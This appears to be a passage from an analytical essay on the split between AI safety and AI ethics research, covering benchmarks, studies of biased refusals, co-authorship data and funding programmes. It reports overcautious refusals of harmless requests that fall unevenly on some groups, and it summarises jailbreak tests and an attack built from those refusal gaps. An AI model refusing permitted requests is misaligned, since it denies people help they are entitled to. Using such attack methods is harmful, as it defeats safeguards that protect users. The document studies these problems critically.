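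*Decomposed Trust* (2025) reuses some of DecodingTrust's tests, including one for jailbreaks and one for fairness. The jailbreak test adds instructions meant to suppress a model's ethical safeguards, then measures how often the model classifies immoral conduct as "not wrong". The fairness test has the model make predictions about people from a standard dataset and compares how often each group gets a positive prediction. A developer could improve either result without affecting the other. These suites make both kinds of result easier to look up, but they provide no guidance on what to do when one improves and the other gets worse.

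AILuminate, a benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, gives a model one overall grade and one for each kind of hazard, but none for separate groups of people. *AILuminate* (2025) describes five grades, from Poor to Excellent, based on the percentage of a model's responses that violate a safety standard. Excellent requires 0.1% or less. Ordinary refusals don't count as violations, so a developer can raise the grade by making the model refuse more, regardless of which users it refuses.

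MLCommons has since added tests of how models perform under attack. It calls the drop in a model's safety score under attack the "Resilience Gap" and reports that none of 39 models did as well under attack as in ordinary use. Like the WILDS test on new hospitals, this compares a model's performance in two conditions, whereas a fairness test would compare its performance for two groups.

The current version, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), covers eleven of AILuminate's twelve hazard categories. Each response gets one score for legitimising harm and another for enabling it, and a separate document sets the thresholds for a violation. This would suit a joint benchmark, because the two communities could share the scored responses and still set different thresholds.

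### Safetywashing

Developers can also pass off improvements in general ability as improvements in safety, a practice that Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call "safetywashing" in their paper of that name. To find which benchmarks allow this, they collected the results of 26 chat models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They calculated the direction along which the models' results varied most, and used each model's position along it as its capability score.

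They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, scored so that higher always meant safer, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. Correlations range from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

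| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, open questions | Bias | −37.3% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Bias | 28.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| BBQ, settled questions | Answering correctly from the text | 76.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
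| ANLI | Robustness to misleading language tasks | 81.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to misuse | −31.4% |
| GCG | Resistance to automatically optimised attacks | −28.4% |

More capable models did better on BBQ's settled questions, which mostly test reading comprehension, but not on its open ones. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on the settled questions as a safety metric. Readers who see BBQ in a company's safety results therefore need to know which set of questions the company used.

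The figures also undermine one possible reason for leaving bias out of safety research, that bias will disappear as models become more capable. By Ren and colleagues' standard, most of the bias tests measure something about as distinct from capability as the jailbreak tests do. The ethics and robustness results varied by test. Scores for recognising moral considerations rose with capability, but scores for behaving well in the games did not.

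A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. Suppose wrongful loan refusals in the worst-affected group fall from 30% to 15% as a bank moves to more capable models. The benchmark could correlate perfectly with capability and still show that refusals are three times the 5% limit. Ren and colleagues want safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will remain as models grow. This is a sensible way to plan research, but it does little for applicants whom current models wrongly refuse.

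The correlations also depend on which models researchers compare, and when. Ren and colleagues accept that ANLI may have measured something distinct in earlier models. They also found that the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its results, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models. The score may still be useful for comparing methods on a single model. They point out that a low correlation does not show that a test is good. A badly designed bias test could have a low correlation because its results are mostly noise.

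### The proposed joint benchmark

Roytburg and Miller call the two fields' empirical standards "almost entirely disjoint". They propose a benchmark that would require a model to both resist jailbreaks and satisfy group fairness constraints, but they don't specify the constraints.

Suppose a bank is testing three versions of a customer chatbot. It sends each version disguised requests for help with fraud, such as forging a payslip, and harmless questions from two groups of customers, A and B. Group B makes up 10% of customers and writes in a dialect that is less common in the model's training data. The combined score is the average of the percentage of fraud requests blocked and the percentage of harmless questions answered.

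| Version | Successful attacks | Harmless questions refused, group A | Harmless questions refused, group B | Harmless questions refused, all | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4% | 6% | 4.2% | 87.9 |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 25% | 7.0% | 94.0 |
| 3 | 8% | 5% | 9% | 5.4% | 93.3 |

Version 2 stops three quarters of the attacks that got past version 1, but it also refuses a quarter of group B's harmless questions. It still ranks first on the combined score, because group B is so small that its extra refusals add only 1.9 percentage points to the overall refusal rate.

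A joint constraint sets a limit on each problem, so a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on the other. Suppose the bank requires that at most 10% of attacks succeed and that the groups' refusal rates differ by at most 5 percentage points. Version 1 then fails on attacks, version 2 fails on the difference in refusal rates, and version 3 meets both limits.

These two limits are not enough, however, because a chatbot that refused everything would satisfy both. No attack would succeed, and the groups would be treated equally badly. The bank also needs a limit on refusals in the worst-affected group. If S is the share of attacks that succeed and W_g is the share of harmless questions from group g that the chatbot refuses, the full constraint might be

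$$S\le10\%,\qquad \max_g W_g-\min_g W_g\le5\%,\qquad \max_g W_g\le10\%$$

*Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating fairness in generative models, offers a toy rule that flags a model if refusal rates for two groups differ by more than 10 percentage points or if the rate of stereotypes exceeds 5% for any group. The rule keeps refusals in the data but does not cover resistance to attack.

### Evidence of unequal refusals

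Something like this change happened between versions 1 and 2 of Meta's Llama models. Chehbouni and colleagues gave them harmless sentences to complete, each containing a name associated with a particular group. Harmful answers fell from 6% for the first Llama model to about 0% for the Llama 2 chat models, but refusals rose from none for the first model to 44% for the largest Llama 2 model.

Some refusals were themselves insulting. When a sentence said that Mohammed had signed his children up for something, the largest model declined to suggest activities that might promote violence, but when the name was John, it suggested an art class. An automatic toxicity classifier flagged none of the outputs, presumably because the refusals were polite.

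In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested whether standard bias measures can detect unequal refusals. They asked three small models about American and North Korean people with various mental health conditions, for example whether to help them with housing. In one set of prompts, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In another set, it refused 58 and 33, respectively. The other two models refused none.

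Many audits discard refusals before scoring, which removes this disparity from the data. Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back and applied seven measures, including word lists and AI judges. None detected the disparity, and some made it look smaller. Without the refusals, responses about North Koreans in the first set scored 2.16 times as high for bias on one word list as responses about Americans. Including the refusals reduced the ratio to 1.95, because a polite refusal contains few of the listed words. The ratio rose on another list, but only because that list contained the word "can", which the software found in "can't".

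Even an accurate judge would miss the problem if it saw one response at a time, because the unfairness is a difference between two refusal rates. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting refusals by group alongside bias in the answers. All the refusals they found came from one small model, but uneven refusals also occur elsewhere. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about pictures of people. Four rarely refused anyone, but Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the time for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people.

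A model may also treat users differently depending on which group they belong to. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that GPT-3.5's refusals varied with the age, gender and ethnicity that users gave. A benchmark that varies only the people mentioned in a question would not detect this.

### How close recent studies come to a joint measure

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured wrongful refusals and harmful compliance together in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. The correlation between the two across 21 open models was −0.03, so a model's refusal rate on harmless requests barely predicted how often it helped with harmful ones. The table shows results for four of the models on one of the study's benchmarks.

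| Model | Harmful prompts with an unsafe answer | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

Qwen did better than Llama on both measures and Airavata did badly on both, which suggests that developers can prevent harmful answers without accepting many wrongful refusals. But averages again hid differences between groups. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to only 0.19% of hateful prompts about Jewish people, but it refused 16.32% of harmless ones. Another Llama model refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish.

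In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) measured how well models protect different groups from abuse. They put the names of 41 groups into the same 800 requests for hateful or demeaning text. Among the nationalities they tested, the models refused most often when the target was Mexican and least often when it was American, Canadian or French. Khorramrouz and Levy then used these differences to design an attack that made models comply with requests they had refused. Unequal protection can therefore be a security weakness as well as a fairness problem, so safety researchers also have a reason to measure it.

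The closest thing to a joint benchmark is MiJaBench, which Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) present in *Safety Is Not Universal*. It contains 43,961 jailbreak attempts in English and Portuguese to elicit hateful text about 16 minority groups. In tests of 14 models, the share of attempts a single model resisted varied by up to 42% between groups. In English, resistance was about 12 percentage points above average for attempts targeting Black people and 8 points below for those targeting disabled people.

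Their results are another reason for caution about correlations with capability. Average resistance rose from 2% to 16% between the smallest and largest Qwen models they compared, but the differences between groups also grew, which a ranking by average resistance would not have shown.

Brito and colleagues also trained a small model to refuse more of these attacks. Its resistance to attacks on Native Americans rose from 32% to 73%, even though they had left that group out of the training data. This is encouraging, but MiJaBench has no harmless requests, so they could not tell whether the model had learned to recognise abuse or had started refusing any mention of a minority. This is the difference between versions 2 and 3 in the bank example.

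Researchers could add the missing part without much difficulty by pairing each attack with a harmless request about the same group and reporting the rates for both. Al Hasan and Biswas already do much of this with existing test sets, but unlike Brito and colleagues, they don't systematically disguise the harmful requests. The harmless requests would have to resemble ordinary use, because *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that safety training suppresses bias mainly on tasks that look like bias tests.

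Even with better data, someone would have to decide which refusals are wrongful and how many are too many. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no benchmark can measure whether a system is ethical, because doing so assumes an agreed and objective standard of ethics. They would rather have researchers say which values they are measuring and whose values those are. The developers of a joint benchmark could do this by publishing its limits and the reasons for them. The bank, for example, would have to explain why it may turn away up to 10% of group B's harmless questions, and say whether anyone in group B had agreed to that figure.

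## What publication data show about collaboration

Researchers who shared an agenda would probably publish together, so conference papers are a good place to look for evidence of one. Two studies have analysed thousands of these papers. Roytburg and Miller mapped who writes papers with whom and report a deep divide, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what the two communities write about and report a good deal of common ground. These results are compatible, but both depend heavily on how the researchers assigned papers to each community.

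### A map of co-authors

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing. The others are FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They listed 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms and kept every paper that matched at least one. Many of these papers were irrelevant, so they used a language model to check whether each was mainly about AI safety or AI ethics. This left 6,442 papers.

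They gave each paper a score based on the terms it matched:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{safety matches}}{\text{safety matches}+\text{ethics matches}}$$

A paper with a score of 1 is pure safety, one with a score of 0 is pure ethics, and one with any score in between is mixed. Authors are scored in the same way, by combining the scores of their papers.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
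| All 6,442 papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| The 4,564 authors with at least two papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. If authors had chosen partners without regard to these labels, about half of collaborations would have stayed within a community.

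The papers themselves look less divided. When Roytburg and Miller linked papers that shared an author, 71.2% of the links were between papers in the same community, and only 46.5% of the links from safety papers led to other safety papers. They attribute the difference to a few authors who publish on both subjects and so connect many papers.

### What the labels assume

Roytburg and Miller's list of safety terms includes "interpretability", "explainability", "AI robustness", "distributional shift" and "human feedback". They also instructed the language model to class interpretability, robustness and value alignment as safety. A FAccT paper about explaining loan refusals could therefore count as pure safety. Because they assigned most of the shared problems to safety before they started counting, their map is unsuitable for finding out which community works on those problems.

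Some of the terms are also broad. "Testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, so a study of discrimination in hiring could count as mixed because it mentions validating its results. Even a paper that does combine the two subjects need not involve both communities. Karvonen and Marks's hiring study would probably count as mixed, although neither author came to it from the ethics community.

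In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) drew the boundaries differently, using language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences into four classes: safety, ethics, general machine learning, and the reliability and explanation of narrow or deployed models. The loan paper would probably fall into the last class, outside both communities. By their count, safety grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics.

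Silva and Oduro also found that 78% of ethics papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 11% of safety papers. Part of this gap follows from their definition of ethics as research on harms to people and groups. They would probably have classed a safety researcher's paper on racial bias as ethics. Even allowing for this, very few safety papers mentioned race (8 of 2,182).

Roytburg and Miller's figure of 83.1% has two further problems. One is that it does not seem to count mixed authors as a separate group. Suppose that 46.9% of collaborations join two safety researchers, 36.2% join two ethics researchers and 16.9% join one of each. These shares reproduce all three published percentages, and they already add up to 100%. Roytburg and Miller must have either dropped the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side, and they do not say which. If they dropped them,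 the figure leaves out half of the authors, including those most likely to work with both communities.

The other problem is that authors get their labels from papers they wrote with each other. Two people who write all their papers together will always have the same label, whatever their backgrounds. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but this breaks the link between coauthorship and labels, so it cannot correct for it. They could instead have shuffled the papers' labels and then recalculated each author's label.

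The large share of mixed authors might suggest that there is hardly any divide, but this would be a mistake. If authors wrote on safety and ethics at random, in the proportions found among the papers, the share of two-paper authors with a mixed label would be

$$1-0.446^2-0.459^2\approx0.59$$

or 59%, and it would be higher for authors with more papers. The actual share is 51%, so authors do specialise, though far less strictly than the figure of 83.1% suggests.

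### Bridges and distances

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the communities depends on a few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers, and found that 88.1% of these chains ran through the 5% of authors with the most co-authors. (Their abstract attributes this to 5% of papers, but the results count authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%. The result therefore mostly reflects co-authorship in general, since authors with many collaborators are on most of the short chains between any two groups. *What holds AI safety together?*, in which social science PhD students studied 200 papers, found that a small group of researchers with several affiliations also connects researchers within AI safety.

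The same comparison weakens the claim that these connections are unusually fragile. After Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the top 5% carried 50.8% of the remaining chains in the real network and 47.5% in the shuffled one. A simpler test supports their claim better. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of collaborations that stayed within one community from 83.1% to 90.7%, which suggests that well-connected people account for a disproportionate share of collaborations between the communities.

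The next table shows the number of author pairs that a chain of a given length can connect. A one-step chain joins two people who have written a paper together.

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

An ethics researcher is more likely to be connected within five steps to a randomly chosen safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Ethics research is loosely connected, perhaps because its teams are smaller, since there are about as many ethics-only papers as safety-only papers but a third more people wrote only on safety. The two communities still have less contact than expected by chance. Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels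 are shuffled. The gap is clearest at three steps, where a researcher might still get an introduction through a colleague.

The data therefore support the claim that researchers work with their own community more than chance would predict and have few close contacts in the other. Roytburg and Miller go further and suggest that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Co-authorship data cannot settle this, because people who disagree about what matters would also avoid writing papers together. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) similarly objects that the analysis shows that the communities are insular but not whether their ideals conflict. It proposes measuring the conflict directly, for example by testing how often methods that stop a model from inventing facts also improve abilities it could use to deceive people.

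### Shared topics and different purposes

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by source rather than by the words they contained. Their ethics collection includes all 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES since 2018. Their safety collection has 1,780 papers, drawn from an earlier set of peer-reviewed work and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints. The total is 3,555 papers, up from 3,550 in the study's first version (March 2026).

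In this study, a FAccT paper on interpretability counts as ethics, so the method is much better suited to finding overlaps. But Collective Constitutional AI also counts as ethics because it appeared at FAccT, although several of its authors worked at Anthropic. The ethics collection also omits fairness research that appeared only at the large machine-learning conferences.

The two researchers drew up detailed lists of the risks and remedies that each community studies. One of them read the title and abstract of every paper and assigned it up to three categories from each list. A paper counted as an overlap if it fitted a category from the other community's list. Only one person assigned the categories, so there is no way to tell how often a second reader would have disagreed.

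The overlaps include all three of the problems that earlier authors had proposed as common ground.

| Topic | Typical concern in ethics papers | Typical concern in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explanations that are missing, unsuitable or impossible to act on | Understanding, monitoring and controlling what a model does |
| Distribution shift | Whether a model stays fair when the data change | Whether it still performs well, including among other agents and while it keeps learning |
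| Value learning | Finding out what different people value and building it into systems | Learning rewards from demonstrations or human feedback |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also noticed that ethics researchers want explanations so that they can hold someone accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent failures. Ethics researchers often involve people affected by AI systems in their studies, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor models' written reasoning, a method Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not find in the ethics papers they collected up to July 2025. Both communities use autoencoders, ethics researchers to study bias in a model's representations and safety researchers to discover concepts that people can interpret.

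To see whether the communities were growing closer, they converted the text of each paper into a vector and compared every ethics paper with every safety paper from the same year. The similarity of two papers with vectors u and v is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is higher when the texts are closer in meaning. The average rose over the years, mainly because safety papers moved towards the typical ethics paper. This is a welcome sign for anyone who hopes for a joint agenda, but a weak one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers' use of AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. Both communities also turned to language models in these years, and two papers about chatbots will use many of the same words even if one measures stereotypes and the other measures jailbreaks.

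### Four modes of engagement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four modes of responding to the tensions between the AI ethics and AI safety communities. In a revised version of their study, they had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the full text of all but 19 papers. It scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other community and on how far it combines the two communities' concerns. These two scores determined which of the four modes the paper was assigned.

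| Mode | What researchers do | Possible benefit | Danger | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | Exposes whose evidence and opinions carry weight | Personal attacks and caricature | 32 |
| Disengagement | Leave the tensions alone | Keeps attention on technical work | Stereotypes about the other side persist | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Share venues but keep separate agendas | Broad coalitions and a united front towards regulators | Problems between the two agendas go unstudied | 72 |
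| Critical bridging | Map disagreements and cooperate on selected problems | Cooperation without hiding the disagreements | Compromise where confrontation was needed | 59 |

Disengagement accounted for 95.4% of the papers and critical bridging for less than 2%. Ethics papers were more often confrontational than safety papers, which more often fell under coexistence or bridging.

The figure for disengagement overstates how often researchers refuse to engage. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but a paper gets the lowest engagement score simply for never mentioning the other community. A study of why adversarial training works badly on pictures of cats could get that score without any such refusal. The scale also gives little credit for shared tools, since a paper that uses the other community's topics or techniques "purely as methodology"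 scores only 2 out of 4 for integration. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which removed gender from a classifier mainly to test a method, would probably score no higher. This scoring is fair if the aim is to find joint problem statements, but it means both communities can adopt a technique without changing the count.

### The case for starting with problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, which they argue should mean working on shared problems rather than connecting the communities or reconciling their worldviews. Connecting the communities may be infeasible because their priorities and funding sources differ, and undesirable because a forced merger could weaken both lines of research. Reconciling worldviews would mean dealing with deep moral and political disagreements, such as how much the distant future matters. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave both tasks to sociologists and anthropologists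 who can study the communities directly.

Researchers can work on the same problem without agreeing about which risks matter most. One who thinks extinction is the main danger and one who thinks it is a distraction could both want to know whether a model's stated reason for refusing a loan matches its computation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expect that such work would eventually bring the communities closer, because it would create new places for them to meet. They do not claim that it would settle every tension, or even the main ones. When the communities want incompatible remedies, such as banning a system and making it more reliable, they have to negotiate rather than rely on shared work.

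Their case is only partly convincing, because the overlaps they found are mostly in topic. Two groups of researchers who both study distribution shift do not share a problem until someone writes down a failure that both want to prevent. The satellite-image test in *WILDS* comes closer to describing such a failure than most of the overlaps they list.

### Why overlap does not require collaboration

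Two research communities can study the same topics without writing any papers together. Suppose fairness researchers write 100 papers on distribution shift and safety researchers write another 100. Counting papers by topic would suggest that the subject is equally important to both communities, but co-authorship data might show no connection between them.

Shared techniques do not require collaboration either, because researchers can take a method from a published paper or download the code. Karvonen and Marks could adapt concept erasure to hiring decisions without writing a paper with the people who first used it on word embeddings. Working with someone from the other community is harder, because the partners have to agree on a question, a measure of success and a venue, and their usual colleagues may value the result less. If each side mainly needs the other's tools, it has little reason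 to collaborate.

An author can also work on both subjects alone or with familiar colleagues. This helps explain why half of the authors in Roytburg and Miller's network were mixed but fewer than a tenth of the papers were. Someone who writes one paper on jailbreaks and another on gender bias becomes a mixed author without working with an ethics researcher.

Neither study recorded who led the projects. A safety team that adds a fairness consultant to its author list creates the same link as two senior researchers who plan a project together. Neither study looked at who paid for the research, so Open Philanthropy's funding of several papers on worst-group error does not appear in the results. Roytburg and Miller left out citations because they considered them a noisy sign of influence. Critiques of RLHF that cite work from the other side would therefore not appear on the map of co-authors.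 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's engagement score takes account of a passing citation, but they did not trace how often each community cites the other or why.

Roytburg and Miller have made their filtered data public, so other researchers could fill some of these gaps. They could discard any of the 609 mixed papers that count as mixed only because of a word like "validation". For each remaining paper, they could check the first and last authors' earlier work, the funding acknowledgements and the later citations.

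## Why few projects were led and funded by both sides

Publication data do not show who chose a project's questions or who paid for it. Suppose the ethics researcher and the safety researcher want to test together whether the bank's model wrongly refuses more applicants from one district during a recession. They need a funder whose call for proposals covers the question and a lead investigator willing to put it ahead of other work. They also need a conference or journal that credits both of them for the answer, and an institution that will continue the test after the grant ends.

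### Two American grant programmes

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds university research, has run one programme on AI fairness and another on AI safety, each with private partners. NSF and Amazon announced Fairness in AI in 2019 and each planned to commit up to $10 million over three years, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness in Artificial Intelligence*. NSF's safety programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years in partnership with Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. The table compares the safety call with the last fairness call, which had an August 2021 deadline.

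| | Fairness in AI (2021 call) | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (2023 call) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned funding | $7.6 million for the round | $20 million for two rounds |
| Largest grant | $1 million, up to three years | $1.5 million, up to four years |
| Parts of NSF in charge | Computing and social science | Computing only |
| Lead investigator | Must bring expertise in computer science | No similar rule |
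| What applicants had to show | Importance to fairness, new computer science, use in real systems, a plan for evaluation | A precise safety property, the conditions under which it holds, and rigorous evidence |
| Partner's part in the review | None; Amazon saw only summary figures | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe but not decide |

The safety call covered several problems familiar from safety research, including unjustified confidence in unfamiliar conditions, hidden behaviour that might be found only by inspecting a model's internal logic, and systems that competently pursue unintended objectives. It excluded research on defending systems against attackers, so a project on jailbreaks would have needed funding from another source.

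A proposal on the loan model might have suited either programme. NSF listed finance and criminal justice among the applications of its safety programme, and its fairness call invited work on algorithms that adjust when training and test data differ because of population subgroups. But the last fairness deadline had passed nearly 19 months before NSF published the safety call, so the two researchers would have had to use the terms of whichever community's programme was open when they applied.

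The fairness programme made 21 grants in its first two rounds. Another 13, worth up to $9.5 million, followed in 2022, according to Amazon Science, the company's research website. Some of these dealt with problems that safety researchers also study. A team at the University of Texas at Dallas proposed to keep models fair when the data change, as loan risks did during the COVID-19 pandemic, when jobs and incomes changed rapidly. A team at the University of Illinois planned tests of whether speech recognisers work for people with regional accents or disabilities, including "glass-box" tests to locate the sounds that cause errors. Cynthia Rudin's group at Duke University received $625,000 for interpretable methods of treating critically ill patients.

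NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects in the first round of the safety programme. Many concerned robots, self-driving cars or power systems. One, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, aimed partly to prevent bias and discrimination. Harvard, Illinois and the University of Pennsylvania won grants from both programmes, for separate projects. So both programmes funded some work relevant to fairness and safety together, and the people needed for a joint project probably worked near each other at these universities. But neither programme required teams to include researchers from both communities.

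### What a technical call leaves out

Many ethics researchers object that technical programmes reduce social questions to the parts a computer scientist can answer. Andrus and colleagues' "solutionism" trap is one version of this objection. The fairness programme is a good test of it because NSF clearly tried to avoid the problem. Its social science directorate helped run the programme, and NSF wrote in the call that choosing a measure of fairness "goes beyond the technology domain" and needs the views of policymakers, business leaders and the justice system. When it announced the 2022 awards, NSF noted that some teams included social scientists.

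A sociologist without computing expertise could join a project team but not lead it. NSF required every project to show computational innovation and expected funded projects to broaden the acceptance of AI systems. A researcher who suspected that a county should stop using risk scores for young offenders would have struggled to meet either condition.

One of the 2022 projects shows how this can affect the question. A team led from Bowling Green State University proposed to generate explanations of the scores that juvenile courts use to predict reoffending, then test whether young people and officials understood them. The team also planned to check whether the scores worked equally well for different groups. This research is useful to a teenager who wants to know why a score is high. But in the project description, the team worried that unexplained scores reduce people's "buy-in" to the recommended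 intervention, and assumed that courts would go on using scores.

The objection applies to some awards less than others. A Harvard project asked whether the usual statistical definitions of fairness could harm the groups they are meant to protect, and planned to examine a real system for resettling refugees. A technical call for proposals can therefore accommodate doubts about the goal, though less easily the conclusion that nobody should build the system.

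### American priorities in 2025

NSF has archived both calls. It had stopped taking proposals for both programmes by the time it changed its priorities in April 2025, but the change made a successor to the fairness programme less likely. NSF (2025) no longer supports projects whose impact is limited to groups defined by protected characteristics such as race or sex, unless those characteristics are intrinsic to the scientific question and the work fits the agency's priorities.

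NSF also ended existing grants, including some on diversity, environmental justice and misinformation. IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* reported that the first wave affected more than 380 projects. One of them, unnamed in the article, studied how AI could reduce bias in medical information, a subject the fairness programme had also funded. In June 2025, a federal court in California ordered NSF to reinstate some of the terminated grants.

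The lead investigator of a study of loan refusals by ethnicity could reasonably claim the exception, since the study requires comparing ethnic groups. But they would have to persuade NSF of this and risk losing the grant halfway through. A study of average errors in a recession doesn't carry that risk, so a safety researcher who depends on NSF has a practical reason to leave out ethnic comparisons.

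### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British government narrowed the remit of its AI Safety Institute in the same year. According to eWeek, it had launched the institute in November 2023 to explore all the risks of AI, including social harms. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

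The government said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle told the UK Parliament in a written statement that its work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. His department would deal with those issues elsewhere, partly through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, according to the fuller text on Parallel Parliament (2025).

People disagreed about how much had changed. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted its focus had been on security from the start. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute, where Raji and Dobbe had worked, responded on security grounds, warning that advanced models'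 vulnerability to cyberattack could itself threaten national security if governments used the models for defence.

If Hogarth is right, the announcement mostly made an existing division of labour official. That division still matters for problems that involve both bias and misuse. For example, a filter might block fraud but discriminate against people who write in one dialect by refusing a quarter of their harmless questions. The institute could test how well the filter stops fraud, and another part of the department could study the refusals, but the announcement gave neither the job of examining the trade-off.

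### One safety researcher's ranking of research areas

Funders can only support projects that researchers propose, so the priorities of potential lead investigators matter too. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, set out his own unusually clearly in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). He scored ten fields on how much new contributions would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad, and on how neglected each field was. He called the scores entirely subjective. The table gives his scores for six of the fields, each out of ten.

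| Field | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch scored fairness and accountability, two of the ethics community's central subjects, far higher for helpfulness than robustness and preference learning, which safety researchers had adopted as their own. He gave robustness and preference learning low scores because he expected companies to use the results mainly to release products sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on rules. He added that robustness researchers seldom think at length about society and human values, a complaint that many ethics researchers would recognise.

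His argument about industry funding concerns neglect, which he scored separately. He expected business to pay for both kinds of research anyway, because companies need their systems to be reliable before they can sell them and advertisers have long wanted to predict what people like. This forecast has held up well for preference learning, as OpenAI was using RLHF to make its language models more useful to customers within two years.

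Critch valued research on fairness and accountability because it could help meet what he called governance demands, meaning social and political pressure on companies to ensure that AI has certain effects and not others. A company can resist a demand by calling it technically impossible, but this excuse is less convincing if researchers have already published a method that meets the demand. He hoped that work on accountability would also lead researchers to ask more of companies. He pointed out that a drug company needs permission and outside audits to work with dangerous viruses, while a technology company could develop a dangerous AI system in private under no comparable rules.

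He also thought that safety research concentrated too much on one person and one AI system. Suppose people hand tasks to AI systems a million times, and each time there is a small independent chance of catastrophe. To be just 55% sure of avoiding one altogether, the probability p that each handover is safe must satisfy

$$p^{1{,}000{,}000}=0.55,\qquad p\approx0.9999994$$

A thousand successful trials under controlled conditions are far from enough to establish this, especially if the conditions keep changing. Critch therefore considered robustness worth studying for what people could learn from it, but he doubted that new contributions would help much.

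Critch's ranking shows that someone who cares mainly about extinction can have good reasons to work on fairness. But these reasons differ from an ethics researcher's, and the difference would probably affect a joint project. In the comments, Critch wrote that people fight less when things are fairer, which makes everyone safer. Researchers had not yet agreed on the best definition of fairness, but he cared more that technical researchers were thinking about it at all. For the defendants in the COMPAS dispute, however, the definition mattered a great deal.

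### Disagreement in the comments

Paul Christiano, whose 2017 paper on learning from human preferences falls in one of the fields that Critch had scored 1, questioned his account of how companies decide to release a product. If a company releases a system as soon as its reliability R reaches a fixed level X, better research brings the release forward and leaves R unchanged. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities, such as reliability and speed S:

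$$\text{Critch: release when } R\ge X\qquad\qquad \text{Christiano: release when } R+S\ge Y$$

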